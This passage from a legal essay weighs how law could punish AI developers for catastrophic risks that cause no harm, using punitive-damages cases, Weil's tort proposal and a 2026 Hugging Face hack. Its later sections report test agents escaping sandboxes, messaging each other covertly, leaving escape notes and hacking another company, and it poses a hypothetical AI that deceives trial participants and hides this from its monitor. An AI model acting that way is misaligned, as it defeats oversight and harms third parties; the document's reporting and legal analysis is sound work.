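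In one version of the trial, the judge also warned jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways things could have turned out. This made almost no difference: 56 percent held the city liable, compared with 58 percent without the instructions. Kamin and Rachlinski note that more successful techniques had required people to write down reasons other outcomes could have happened. They also acknowledge that a trial may encourage people to assign blame in a way that a planning hearing doesn't, and that their jurors decided without deliberating together.

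The gap doesn't show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility of a "foresight bias", in which people underestimate dangers that haven't yet materialized. If so, the students at the hearing underestimated the danger, and jurors looking back on a release that harmed nobody might do the same.

In A's case, hindsight bias would make the catastrophe look more foreseeable than it was. The jury could then judge a justified risk to be unjustified, or see A as more negligent. An expert who testified that the risk was 1 in 100 could help A, just as the 5 percent estimate helped the farmer. C would have no reason to call that expert, so the prosecutor would have to.

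The bias might matter less to A's guilt than it did to the city's, however. In Duluth, the students' estimates clustered around 10 percent, the risk at which hiring the operator became worthwhile, so a small change could reverse the verdict. The $5 billion precaution, which halves the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, is worth taking whenever the original risk is above 1 in 1,000. A's own estimate was ten times that, so A should have taken the precaution whether or not hindsight makes the risk look even higher. The greater danger is that jurors in C's case will treat a 1 in 100 risk as zero because nothing happened.

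### When a near miss looks like safety

B's incident could make jurors harsher or more lenient. A prosecutor would call it a disaster that almost happened, and hindsight bias would make the file damage look easy to predict. B's lawyer would say that the safeguards had worked, since the system stopped after damaging some files.

People tend to accept the second description. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risk. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argued that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer. It distinguished this felt risk from the risk calculated from statistics. After a near miss, the felt risk can fall even though the calculated risk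 has stayed the same or risen.

So B's executives might become more confident after the incident and keep the system running when they should withdraw it. Jurors could make the same mistake and treat the incident as a reason for leniency rather than as a warning. To prevent this, a prosecutor would need to show how the incident could have become a catastrophe and what stopped it. If B's system stopped only because it happened to reach a computer that was switched off, the incident isn't evidence that B's safeguards worked.

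C has even fewer reminders of the danger. Suppose it releases five more systems, each with the same 1 in 100 risk, and none of them harms anyone. After this good luck, its executives may sincerely believe that the risk is only 1 in 10,000. Because recklessness depends on what a person was aware of, that belief could help C avoid a conviction for recklessness over the next release, even though that release is just as dangerous. A prosecutor could still argue that C should have known better, but would need an offence that covers negligence.

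## Punitive damages measured by harm that might have happened

American civil courts already punish some defendants for harm that never happened. Someone who wins a lawsuit over an injury normally gets compensatory damages, which match the loss. If the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly, a jury can add punitive damages, which also go to the plaintiff but serve to punish the defendant and deter others. The defendant does not go to prison, and the plaintiff usually needs less proof than a prosecutor would.

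### The gunman and the glasses

In *Fleming Landfill, Inc. v. Garnes* (1991), Justice Neely of the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia wrote that a jury setting punitive damages should consider the harm that was likely as well as the harm that occurred. He gave the example of a man who fires wildly into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. The jury could award $10 in compensation and thousands of dollars in punitive damages. In a footnote, he compared this with attempted aggravated robbery, which West Virginia punished as severely as a successful one to deter future gunmen.

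In the case itself, a couple who lived near a landfill had won $105,000 in punitive damages and nothing in compensation. Neely reversed the award and ruled that a jury must find some compensatory damages before it can add punitive ones. Under that rule, the gunman would have owed nothing if he had broken nothing and frightened nobody. B is like the gunman who broke the glasses, and C is like one who broke nothing.

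Two years later, the example helped justify a far larger award in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an oil and gas company, had agreed to pay a smaller company, Alliance, 22 percent of the revenue from wells on a piece of land in West Virginia. TXO then paid $6,000 for a worthless deed and used it to claim that Alliance might not own the oil and gas, hoping to renegotiate the royalties. Alliance spent $19,000 defending itself in court. A jury awarded it the $19,000 and another $10 million in punitive damages.

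Six of the nine justices upheld the award, for different reasons. Justice Stevens, writing for three of them, compared the $10 million with what Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked. Alliance put that loss at between $5 million and $8.3 million, and Stevens thought the award would be acceptable even if the potential loss was only $1 million. Justice Kennedy relied instead on TXO's malice and warned that a case of negligence might be different. The other two thought the Constitution set no limit on the size of such awards.

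Justice O'Connor dissented, mainly because nobody had given the jury any figure for the potential loss. But she agreed that punitive damages could in principle reflect harm that didn't happen. She cited an English case from 1766, in which a man ordered two drummers to flog someone and they went easy on the victim. The judge reasoned that the victim owed this leniency to the drummers, not to the man who gave the order, so the damages could exceed the harm the victim had suffered. Critics of the outcome discount make much the same argument about luck.

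But TXO *wanted* Alliance to lose the money, so the case is a better precedent for punishing attempts than endangerment. The gunman is closer to B, because he may not have wanted to hit anyone. But he was quite likely to hit someone, whereas B thought there was a 1 percent chance that anyone would die. Stevens also did not reduce the potential loss to reflect the chance that TXO's scheme would fail. A court that treated B the same way would compare the award with the full harm of the catastrophe, not with one hundredth of it.

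### Three limits on potential harm

The Supreme Court has since become much stricter about large awards. The table shows the main cases:

| Case | Compensation | Punitive damages | Ratio | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garnes* (1991) | None | $105,000 | None | Reversed |
| *TXO* (1993) | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 to 1 | Upheld |
| *Gore* (1996) | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 to 1 | Too high |
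| *State Farm* (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 | Too high |
| *Philip Morris* (2007) | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 to 1 | Sent back to the state court |

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore*, a man discovered that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it to him. The justices told courts to ask three questions about a punitive award: how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and how it compares with other penalties for similar conduct. A majority now accepted Stevens's method of comparing the award with the potential harm, which put the ratio in *TXO* at no more than 10 to 1. Counting potential harm did not help the car's owner, because the repainting had not put anyone at risk of further harm.

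The third question could bring into civil cases the criminal law's practice of punishing conduct less when no harm results. Under the Model Penal Code, the ordinary maximum fine for reckless endangerment is $1,000, so B's lawyers could argue that B had no fair notice that it might have to pay billions. Legislators could answer that argument by raising the fine. O'Connor pointed out in her *TXO* dissent that a $5,000 award for $1 of damage might look excessive until one learned that the legislature had set a $50,000 penalty for the same conduct.

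The insurance company State Farm refused to settle two claims against a customer for the $50,000 that his policy covered, which left him at risk of owing the rest if he lost at trial. He lost, and the judgment was $185,849. State Farm later paid the full amount, but only after suggesting that he and his wife put their property up for sale. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards will be constitutional if they are more than about nine times the compensation. A higher ratio can be allowed when especially outrageous conduct causes only a small financial loss. When the compensation is large, punitive damages may have to be no higher than the compensation.

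This produces an odd result for B. If its system damaged $10,000 worth of files, a court might allow punitive damages many times that amount. If the system did $100 million of damage in an equally dangerous way, B might owe only another $100 million in punitive damages.

The Utah judges had also defended the award by saying that State Farm would be punished in at most one in 50,000 such cases. An economist would see that as a good reason for a high penalty, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that those odds had little to do with the harm to this couple.

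The most serious obstacle for AI cases is probably the U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). A smoker's widow had sued a cigarette company, and her lawyer asked the jury to think about how many other smokers in Oregon had died. The justices held, five to four, that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case. They added that the potential harm courts compare with an award is potential harm to the plaintiff. The owner of the glasses could therefore ask a jury to consider what a bullet would have done to him, but not to everyone else.

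The jury may still consider the danger to the crowd when it decides how reprehensible the gunman was. The Oregon Supreme Court had doubted that jurors could consider harm to others without punishing the defendant for it. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that states must adopt procedures to prevent that confusion.

Some of the reasons for this rule don't apply to a near miss. Other smokers could sue too, so the company might have paid twice for the same deaths. B doesn't face that risk, because people its system never hurt won't sue. But the justices also worried that jurors would have to guess how many other victims there were and how badly they were hurt. Jurors would have to guess even more about a catastrophe that didn't happen.

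State law can be stricter still. Since 2015, West Virginia has capped punitive damages at $500,000 or four times the compensation, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Manchin Injury Law. Under that cap, Alliance would have received $500,000 in punitive damages instead of $10 million.

### Weil's proposal

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts or legislatures use punitive damages to make AI developers pay for catastrophic risks. Weil argues elsewhere that nobody could collect ordinary damages after a large enough catastrophe, so the law has to make developers pay for that risk when a smaller accident happens.

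His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court would then proceed roughly as follows:

1. It orders the developer to pay the participants $10 million in compensation.
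2. It asks whether the incident could easily have been far worse. Here it could have, because a system willing to deceive people might have waited for a chance to do more damage.
3. It estimates the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe when the developer released the system. Weil supposes a 0.2 percent chance of $1 trillion in harm, which is $2 billion on average.
4. It adds $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

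Whether a harm counts as uninsurable depends on how much insurance a developer can buy. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil told Filan that insurance policies currently top out at about $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any company that could show it had more cover. A developer with a $100 billion policy would pay ordinary compensation for any harm below that amount that happened, and only the risk of larger harms would count towards punitive damages.

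Many kinds of incident could qualify. Weil's other example is a system that scams people online to gather resources and takes over its server before somebody shuts it down. The court would ask what risk the developer should have foreseen when it released the system, and would treat the incident as evidence of that risk but not proof. The developer could avoid most of the punitive damages by showing that it had good reason to think the system's only goal was to finish one clinical trial and that it would never attempt anything bigger.

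The award would also depend on whether preventing the small harm would have made the large one less likely. Suppose the participants had fallen ill because the system misread a decimal point in the dose. Preventing that error would have protected them but done little to stop a system from deceiving its supervisors, so the punitive damages should be low. If they had fallen ill because of the deception, the measures that would have protected them might also have helped to prevent a catastrophe. Weil would then make the punitive damages higher, to encourage developers to take those measures.

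The $2 billion in his example covers the whole risk only if every release like this one ends in a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, developers would pay an average of $200 million per release for creating $2 billion of expected harm. To make up the difference, courts would have to award $20 billion in each lawsuit. Weil seems to have something like this in mind when he tells Filan that courts should spread liability for the unrealized risk across the cases they can hear.

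### Would the courts allow it?

Existing law requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil wants to drop this requirement. He thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove recklessness. He also thinks the reason for the award, that compensation alone deters too little, applies to careful developers too. He does not expect judges to agree. A state legislature could change the rule, and he thinks a statute might also address some of the constitutional objections by warning companies in advance. Kennedy's remark about negligence suggests that the justices might still object. The dispute over this requirement does not affect B, who knew about the risk and was reckless.

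The size of the award would be a problem even for B, because the punitive damages in the clinical trial are 200 times the compensation. A plaintiff could try to reduce this ratio by counting potential harm, but after *Philip Morris* only potential harm to the participants counts, not harm to the rest of the world.

Suppose the catastrophe would have killed every participant, and the court values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure that US regulators use. If the court counts the $10 million in full, as Stevens might have done, then $20 million in punitive damages is about twice the harm. If the court multiplies the $10 million by the 0.2 percent chance, the potential harm is $20,000. Adding the $100,000 of actual harm brings the total to $120,000, and the award is 167 times that. The same award could be acceptable or far too high, depending on whether the court adjusts for probability.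 The phrase "likely to result" in *Gore* suggests that a 1 in 500 chance might not count at all.

### Would it make AI safer?

Weil's scheme needs near misses that reveal the danger, and the most capable systems might not produce them. Filan worries that a system will either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the scheme would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to give such warnings. But he points out that the threat of damages can work without many actual incidents. If a company thinks its system will probably cause a costly near miss before it causes a catastrophe, it has a reason to fix the system first, and a court may never have to award anything.

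This reply works well for systems that are clumsy, impatient or interested only in a narrow task. The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can cause trouble that other people notice. The reply is weaker for a system patient enough to behave well until it can cause a catastrophe, though Weil sees no strong reason to expect warnings to be rare.

Juries may not be able to estimate the risk, because they would have to choose between experts who could disagree enormously. Changing the 0.2 percent in Weil's example to 2 percent would raise the award from $2 billion to $20 billion. He also gives Filan the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. Nearly all of the award would therefore depend on the smaller probability, which is much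 harder to estimate.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of its size. A regulator has to make that estimate before anything goes wrong, whereas a jury can learn from how the system failed. He adds that juries need to be right only on average, because developers will respond to what they expect to pay. Jurors' mistakes would average out if they were random, but hindsight may push all their estimates up, or the lack of a disaster may push them all down. In *TXO*, O'Connor feared that jurors may also have been biased against a wealthy company from outside the state, because the plaintiffs' lawyers had dwelt on its wealth.

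The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested giving juries less freedom. His formula would increase punitive damages for each item an incident met on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil objects that many of the items are matters of degree, such as how far a system is improving itself, and that the formula corresponds only loosely to actual risk. The formula would at least make damages more predictable, and Weil would welcome a better one.

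A company might also spend its money preventing small incidents and leave the large risk unchanged, like the one that bought only a filter for minor intrusions. Weil acknowledges this danger. Linking the award to whether the same precautions would prevent both the small incident and the catastrophe should help, because a company would then save little in punitive damages by preventing incidents unrelated to catastrophes. But this would make the jury's task even harder, because it would have to estimate how a hypothetical precaution would have affected a hypothetical disaster.

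Companies might also avoid learning about the risks. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their systems, even though everyone else depends on them to do so. An internal test that put the risk at 1 in 100 would be a plaintiff's best evidence. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government or neutral experts to check developers' safety work in advance.

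Courts can respond to concealment because, under *Garnes*, jurors should consider whether the defendant tried to cover up the harm. Punishing a company for not running a test is harder. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which might help more, because an insurer could refuse to cover an untested system.

### Charging B for a risk that C also took

Criminal law punishes less when the harm didn't happen, whereas Weil starts with a small harm that did happen and adds the expected cost of a much larger one that could have. If a release had the same risk as the clinical trial, a developer in B's position would owe $2 billion on top of the cost of the damaged files, while one in C's position would owe nothing.

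Critics of the discount should like that Weil bases B's award on the risk B took, not on how many files B's system happened to damage. But they can't accept that C owes nothing for taking the same risk. The damaged files were bad luck for B, so the scheme replaces the discount between A and B with a new one between B and C. The problem gets worse if near misses are rare and the court multiplies B's award by ten to compensate. B would then pay $20 billion for creating $2 billion of expected harm, with the extra $18 billion making up for nine luckier developers who paid nothing.

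A critic could still support this as a way to deter developers. Before their releases, B and C faced the same chance of a near miss and therefore the same threat of punitive damages. The award is then like David Lewis's penal lottery, except that a court would still exist to punish the loser. Kadish's objection to the lottery would apply to B, however, because losing a fair draw doesn't make B deserve to pay for other people's risks.

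Defenders of the discount, by contrast, can easily explain why B should pay more than C, since only B damaged anything, but the damage might justify only a small difference. Moore could say B deserves the rest for its culpability, as long as A would pay even more. A would, if the courts survived, because it would owe compensation for all the deaths and lose everything it had. Lippke thinks desert depends mainly on harm, so he would have to justify most of the $2 billion as deterrence.

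Defenders could also ask why a hundred trial participants should get $20 million each for a danger to the whole world. Weil considers sending part of the money to a fund for AI safety instead. That would make the award look more like a fine, and a company might reasonably ask for the protections of a criminal trial before paying it. In *State Farm*, the justices were concerned that punitive damages serve the same purposes as criminal penalties without those protections. Some overlap is avoidable, since under *Garnes*, judges should reduce punitive damages if a criminal court has already punished the defendant for the same conduct.

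The two sides could agree more easily if they stopped treating the award as punishment. Weil would charge a careful developer as well as a reckless one, so his award doesn't have to express blame. It works more like a price for imposing risk on others, and neither side has to think a price must match what someone deserves. But a court that wanted to blame B for its recklessness would then need another penalty.

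A price for risk should apply to C as well, and the insurance requirement matters most here. Under Weil's proposal, developers would need more cover for systems with more dangerous capabilities. B and C would both pay a premium before release, so C would pay something for the risk even if nothing ever went wrong. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy or fund its own cover would not be allowed to release its system.

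## What an AI developer could be charged with without a catastrophe

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into computers at another company, Hugging Face. Nobody died, so the official response gives some idea of how the law would treat a developer in B's position. The main difference is that B, unlike OpenAI, had released its system.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several of the company's models could hack. OpenAI tested the models on 898 hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. But the sandboxes could fetch software through an internal server, and the agents found flaws in that server that let them reach the internet. They also used the server to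 leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately.

Agents that got stuck looked for solutions elsewhere. They found Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet, exploited previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of the company's servers, and took a limited amount of private data. Most already had the answers they needed, but many kept going because they wrongly believed the grading software would also check how they had solved the tasks.

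Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and hire outside forensic specialists. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

By the end of September, OpenAI had notified 100 other organizations about misbehaviour by its models, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The California Attorney General says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

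### Investigations and lawsuits

State and federal officials have so far relied on civil law:

- **Fifteen states:** In August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to stop the tests until it could show that they were safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* cites possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy laws. The group also told OpenAI to keep its records, including any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping, as Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.
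- **Alabama:** The state, which had signed the letter, also subpoenaed OpenAI under its consumer protection laws, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.
- **Federal Trade Commission:** In October, the agency subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation, as described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.
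- **Delaware:** The state's Department of Justice served an investigative subpoena a year after it had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.
- **California:** On November 16, the state sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance. It wants civil penalties and a court order to change how the company works. Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it objects to.

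By early December 2026, no prosecutor had announced criminal charges over the attack against OpenAI or anyone who worked there.

Under consumer protection law, a state can act against a company that misled its customers about safety, even if the product never failed and no one was hurt. California alleges that OpenAI misled people by promising secure test environments and close monitoring that it didn't provide. On this theory the wrong is the false promise, so C would be liable if it had told customers that its system was safe. If C had announced the 1 in 100 risk in advance, the state might have little basis under consumer protection law for challenging the release.

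Unlike the other claims, the public nuisance claim concerns the danger itself. Maintaining a public nuisance is also a crime in California, a misdemeanor ordinarily punishable by up to six months in jail. A prosecutor could in principle charge a developer whose tests endangered many people's property, but the penalty would be tiny compared with the risks in this example.

In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime statute, which also allows civil lawsuits. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law helps a plaintiff who has suffered harm, but it doesn't make a company's failure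 to contain its agents a crime.

A separate suit, filed by a nonprofit in November, seeks an injunction rather than punishment. An injunction governs a company's future conduct, so a court can base it on the danger that remains. If B and C were still running equally dangerous systems, a judge could order both to stop without deciding whether either deserved punishment for what it had already done.

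### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in the spring of 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, over whether ChatGPT played a role in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). Two people died in the shooting. In a separate civil complaint, the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of "utter disregard for the risk to human life".

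Florida also signed the fifteen-state letter about Hugging Face, so the same office has used criminal law in a case where people died and civil law in one where nobody did. This fits the outcome discount, but it is weak evidence because the cases also differ in other ways. A gunman who asks a chatbot for help raises familiar questions about assisting a crime, whereas nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

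### Why hacking charges are difficult

The most obvious federal charge would be under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. One of its offences covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a prosecutor could call it reckless to give a capable model hacking tasks, remove its safeguards and leave it a route to the internet. The paper notes that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the break-in.

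Such a charge would be difficult because recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must be intentional, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained. Cohen and colleagues cite the case of Morris, whose self-replicating program spread across university, government and military computers in 1988 and damaged them without further instructions from him. But Morris released his program onto other people's computers on purpose. His case is therefore a good precedent for charging someone who sends an agent out to explore and doesn't expect the damage it causes, but a poor one for charging a company whose agent escaped.

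A prosecutor might answer that the agents' intentions should count as the company's, as an employee's often do. The agents certainly meant to get into Hugging Face, and in some of their written reasoning they acknowledged that this was probably unauthorized. Above the Law favours judging an AI system's intent by how it behaves, but still concludes that OpenAI and its staff have a very good case that they are not criminally responsible. The law holds companies responsible for their employees partly because employees are people whom a court could also convict. A court would have to extend that rule to software, and judges are usually reluctant to extend criminal statutes in ways a defendant couldn't have predicted.

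In June 2026, a month before the attack, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal prosecutors to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI.

British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to get unauthorized access, and asks whether recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be a crime.

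Section 3ZA of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added in 2015, shows what an endangerment offence for AI developers could look like. It covers a person who knowingly does something unauthorized to a computer and recklessly creates a significant risk of serious damage. If the risk is to human life, the maximum sentence is life in prison, whether or not anybody dies. The section still wouldn't cover a developer whose system escaped by accident, because the developer would not have known that the system was doing anything unauthorized.

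None of these laws would apply to C, whose system didn't break into anything.

### Would an endangerment charge succeed?

Reckless endangerment fits C better, since it requires danger to people rather than a break-in. But California, where OpenAI and several of its competitors are based, has no general offence of this kind. Its closest substitute may be section 387 of the Penal Code, which requires a manager who knows of a serious concealed danger in a product or business practice to promptly tell regulators and warn affected employees. A manager who keeps quiet can get up to three years in prison even if nobody gets hurt.

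Section 387 punishes concealing a danger, so a manager could report the danger and go ahead anyway. The danger must also involve a "substantial probability" of death or serious harm, and C would argue that a 1 in 100 chance is not substantial.

If C had made its decision in a state that does have a general endangerment offence, a prosecutor would have to prove that C knew about the risk, that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, and that it put people in danger.

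#### Awareness of the risk

AI executives have made an unusual number of public statements that prosecutors could use against them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, put the chance of annihilation at about 20 percent earlier that year. In 2023, Altman and Amodei both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three would struggle to convince a jury that they had never considered the possibility of an AI catastrophe.

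But these estimates cover AI as a whole, including systems that other companies will build years from now. Recklessness concerns the risk that a particular decision creates. A car executive who predicts that more than a million people will die on the roads next year hasn't admitted that the brakes on one of her cars are faulty. Amodei could believe that there is a 25 percent chance of disaster and that each of Anthropic's releases lowers it. The public estimates therefore show that an executive took the subject seriously, which makes ignorance a poor defence, but they don't show what the executive thought about a particular release.

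Internal warnings are better evidence. According to OpenAI, in late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity brought down the internal server. The security team opened an incident, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

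The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The state may not need to establish which in a civil suit, but a criminal court would have to decide, because an executive who ignored a warning may have been reckless, while one who missed it was at most negligent.

Whether a company can be convicted may also depend on which of its employees knew about the risk. Under the Model Penal Code, a corporation is generally guilty of a crime like endangerment only if its board or a senior manager committed, authorized or recklessly tolerated it. Warnings that never got past an engineering team would not be enough. Some federal courts have been more willing to add up what different employees knew, which gives less protection to a company that keeps bad news from its executives. A court of appeals accepted this theory in 1987 in a case against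 the Bank of New England.

C is easier to convict on this point because it wrote down an estimate for this release. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments and who approved them, since a documented analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. That advice is sensible if the analysis finds a tiny risk, but if it finds a 1 in 100 chance of mass deaths, the prosecution will use it as key evidence against the company.

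#### A substantial risk

A 1 in 100 chance of mass deaths would probably count as a substantial risk, but it would be hard to prove a figure like that for a real company. OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control show that its agents escaped often, but not how likely each escape was to kill somebody. If one loss of control in 10,000 were fatal, the chance of at least one death from 80 would be about 0.8 percent. If one in 1,000 were fatal, it would be about 8 percent. We can't tell which fatality rate is right from the number of escapes alone.

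Mishcon de Reya expects that, after this attack, the next company in the same position will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen what happened. One developer's near miss warns the others of the risk, so a release that was merely careless in June 2026 could be reckless a year later.

#### Justification

C would probably point to the medicines its system might produce. OpenAI can defend its tests more directly by arguing that a company must find out how well a model can hack before deciding what safeguards it needs. Above the Law compares removing the safeguards to taking the brakes off a car for a crash test, and doubts that testing like OpenAI's is criminally reckless.

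A prosecutor could accept all of this and ask about a narrower decision. OpenAI may have needed to run the tests, but it didn't need to run them on computers with a route to the internet. The agents got out through a server that was there so they could install software, which Mishcon de Reya calls a "single convenience". If a safer way of supplying the software would have taken a few weeks of work, a jury should weigh the benefit of saving those weeks against the risk, not the whole value of knowing what the models can do. Likewise, in C, a cure for cancer can't justify skipping a precaution if the company could have taken it and still found the cure.

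OpenAI also argues that its competitors do the same. Its spokesman said California had singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This matters because recklessness requires a gross departure from law-abiding behaviour, which is harder to show when the whole industry acts the same way.

However, courts don't treat common practice as a complete defense. In 1932 the federal judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs had them. He reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. That was a civil case, and a criminal jury would want a more serious failure. But if all the labs know that their agents escape and keep testing in the same way, that shows they are all aware of the risk, and it doesn't obviously excuse any of them.

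#### People in danger

A charge over the Hugging Face attack would probably fail on this point. The prosecution would have to describe some way in which a person could have been killed or badly hurt, though it wouldn't have to name the people in danger, just as it wouldn't in a case about shooting into a crowd. The agents took data and credentials, and it is hard to see how anyone could have died as a result.

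The California Attorney General lists foreign government databases of health information among the systems that OpenAI's agents broke into. Reading a patient's file exposes private information but doesn't threaten the patient's life. Changing the dose in a hospital's prescription system could kill the patient, so a near miss of that kind would give prosecutors a much stronger case.

C's case involves no incident, so the prosecution would have to rely on safety tests, simulations and C's own estimate. This is easier in the states whose laws cover conduct that "may place" someone in danger.

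Prosecutors in Pennsylvania could also charge a developer with risking a catastrophe, because widespread damage to property can count as a catastrophe. An attack that threatened to wipe the records of thousands of businesses might qualify even if it endangered nobody's life. Pennsylvania's attorney general signed the letter to OpenAI, but the state announced the letter as a matter of consumer protection and data privacy.

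Prosecutors would therefore have the strongest case against an executive who read a written risk estimate for a particular release, saw test results showing how the system could kill people, and turned down a cheap precaution to save time. A case built on interviews about the future of AI would be far weaker, however alarming the interviews were. Prosecutors would probably find the strong evidence only if they already had a reason to search the company's files, and a release like C's gives them none.

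### Proposals for new crimes

Several scholars and commentators have proposed crimes that would fit AI developers better. Whether each crime could apply to C depends largely on whether it requires harm.

Slabe's corporate offence of failing to prevent harm would apply only once enough harm had occurred. Britain already has offences of failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion and fraud. If someone acting for a company pays a bribe to win it business, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery, and the prosecution doesn't have to show that any director knew. A similar offence would suit the Hugging Face attack because the prosecution wouldn't have to show that anybody at OpenAI intended the break-in. The harm threshold would protect companies from prosecution over trivial faults, but it would also let a developer take the same enormous risk year after year without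 committing the offence until the harm was large enough.

Drink-driving law takes the opposite approach by punishing drunk drivers even if they don't crash. An equivalent for AI might make it a crime to run a system above a certain level of hacking ability without a specified kind of isolation. The prosecutor would only have to prove that the developer did this, so nobody would need to argue about probabilities, and B and C would be equally guilty.

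One weakness of the drunk-driving analogy is that a limit is harder to set for AI. Legislators could set an alcohol limit because researchers had compared the blood of drivers who crashed with the blood of drivers who didn't. No comparable data exist for AI catastrophes. AI laws often base their limits on the computing power used to train a system, but this measures the system's size and is only a rough guide to its danger. A limit based on size would cover some harmless systems and miss some small dangerous ones.

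In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024), the legal scholar Athina Sachoulidou considers new endangerment offences and the idea of permissible risk. Some European legal systems use this idea to explain why ordinary driving isn't a crime. Society accepts the small danger to pedestrians as long as drivers follow the rules. A driver who follows them is generally not guilty even if a child runs into the road and is killed.

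For AI, this would make a developer's guilt depend on whether it had followed the rules, not on luck. If A, B and C had all followed them, none would be guilty, not even A. If they had all broken them, all three could be guilty, although a legislature could still punish A more.

But rules for AI go out of date quickly, and C might comply with every one of them while privately believing that there was a 1 in 100 chance of mass deaths. If compliance protects a developer who knows that the rules are inadequate, the law permits a risk that lawmakers never considered. Denying that protection, however, gives developers another reason not to estimate their risks.

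In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposes an international crime of postericide, which she defines as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. The crime requires no harm, so prosecutors wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe after which the developer might never face trial.

Postericide would apply to very few releases. C expected that a disaster would kill a great many people, but not nearly everyone, so C would be guilty only if its system could have threatened the species. Enforcement would be difficult too. The obvious place for such trials is the International Criminal Court, which can try individuals but not companies, and the United States has never joined it. Prosecutors could cite past extinctions of other species, but they would have to prove the danger without a previous case in which this kind of conduct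 wiped out humanity, since there can be none.

### Penalties for breaking safety rules

Some laws already penalize AI developers for breaking safety duties, even if no harm follows. These penalties are civil or administrative, so they don't include prison. The table also includes California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Is harm necessary? |
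|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
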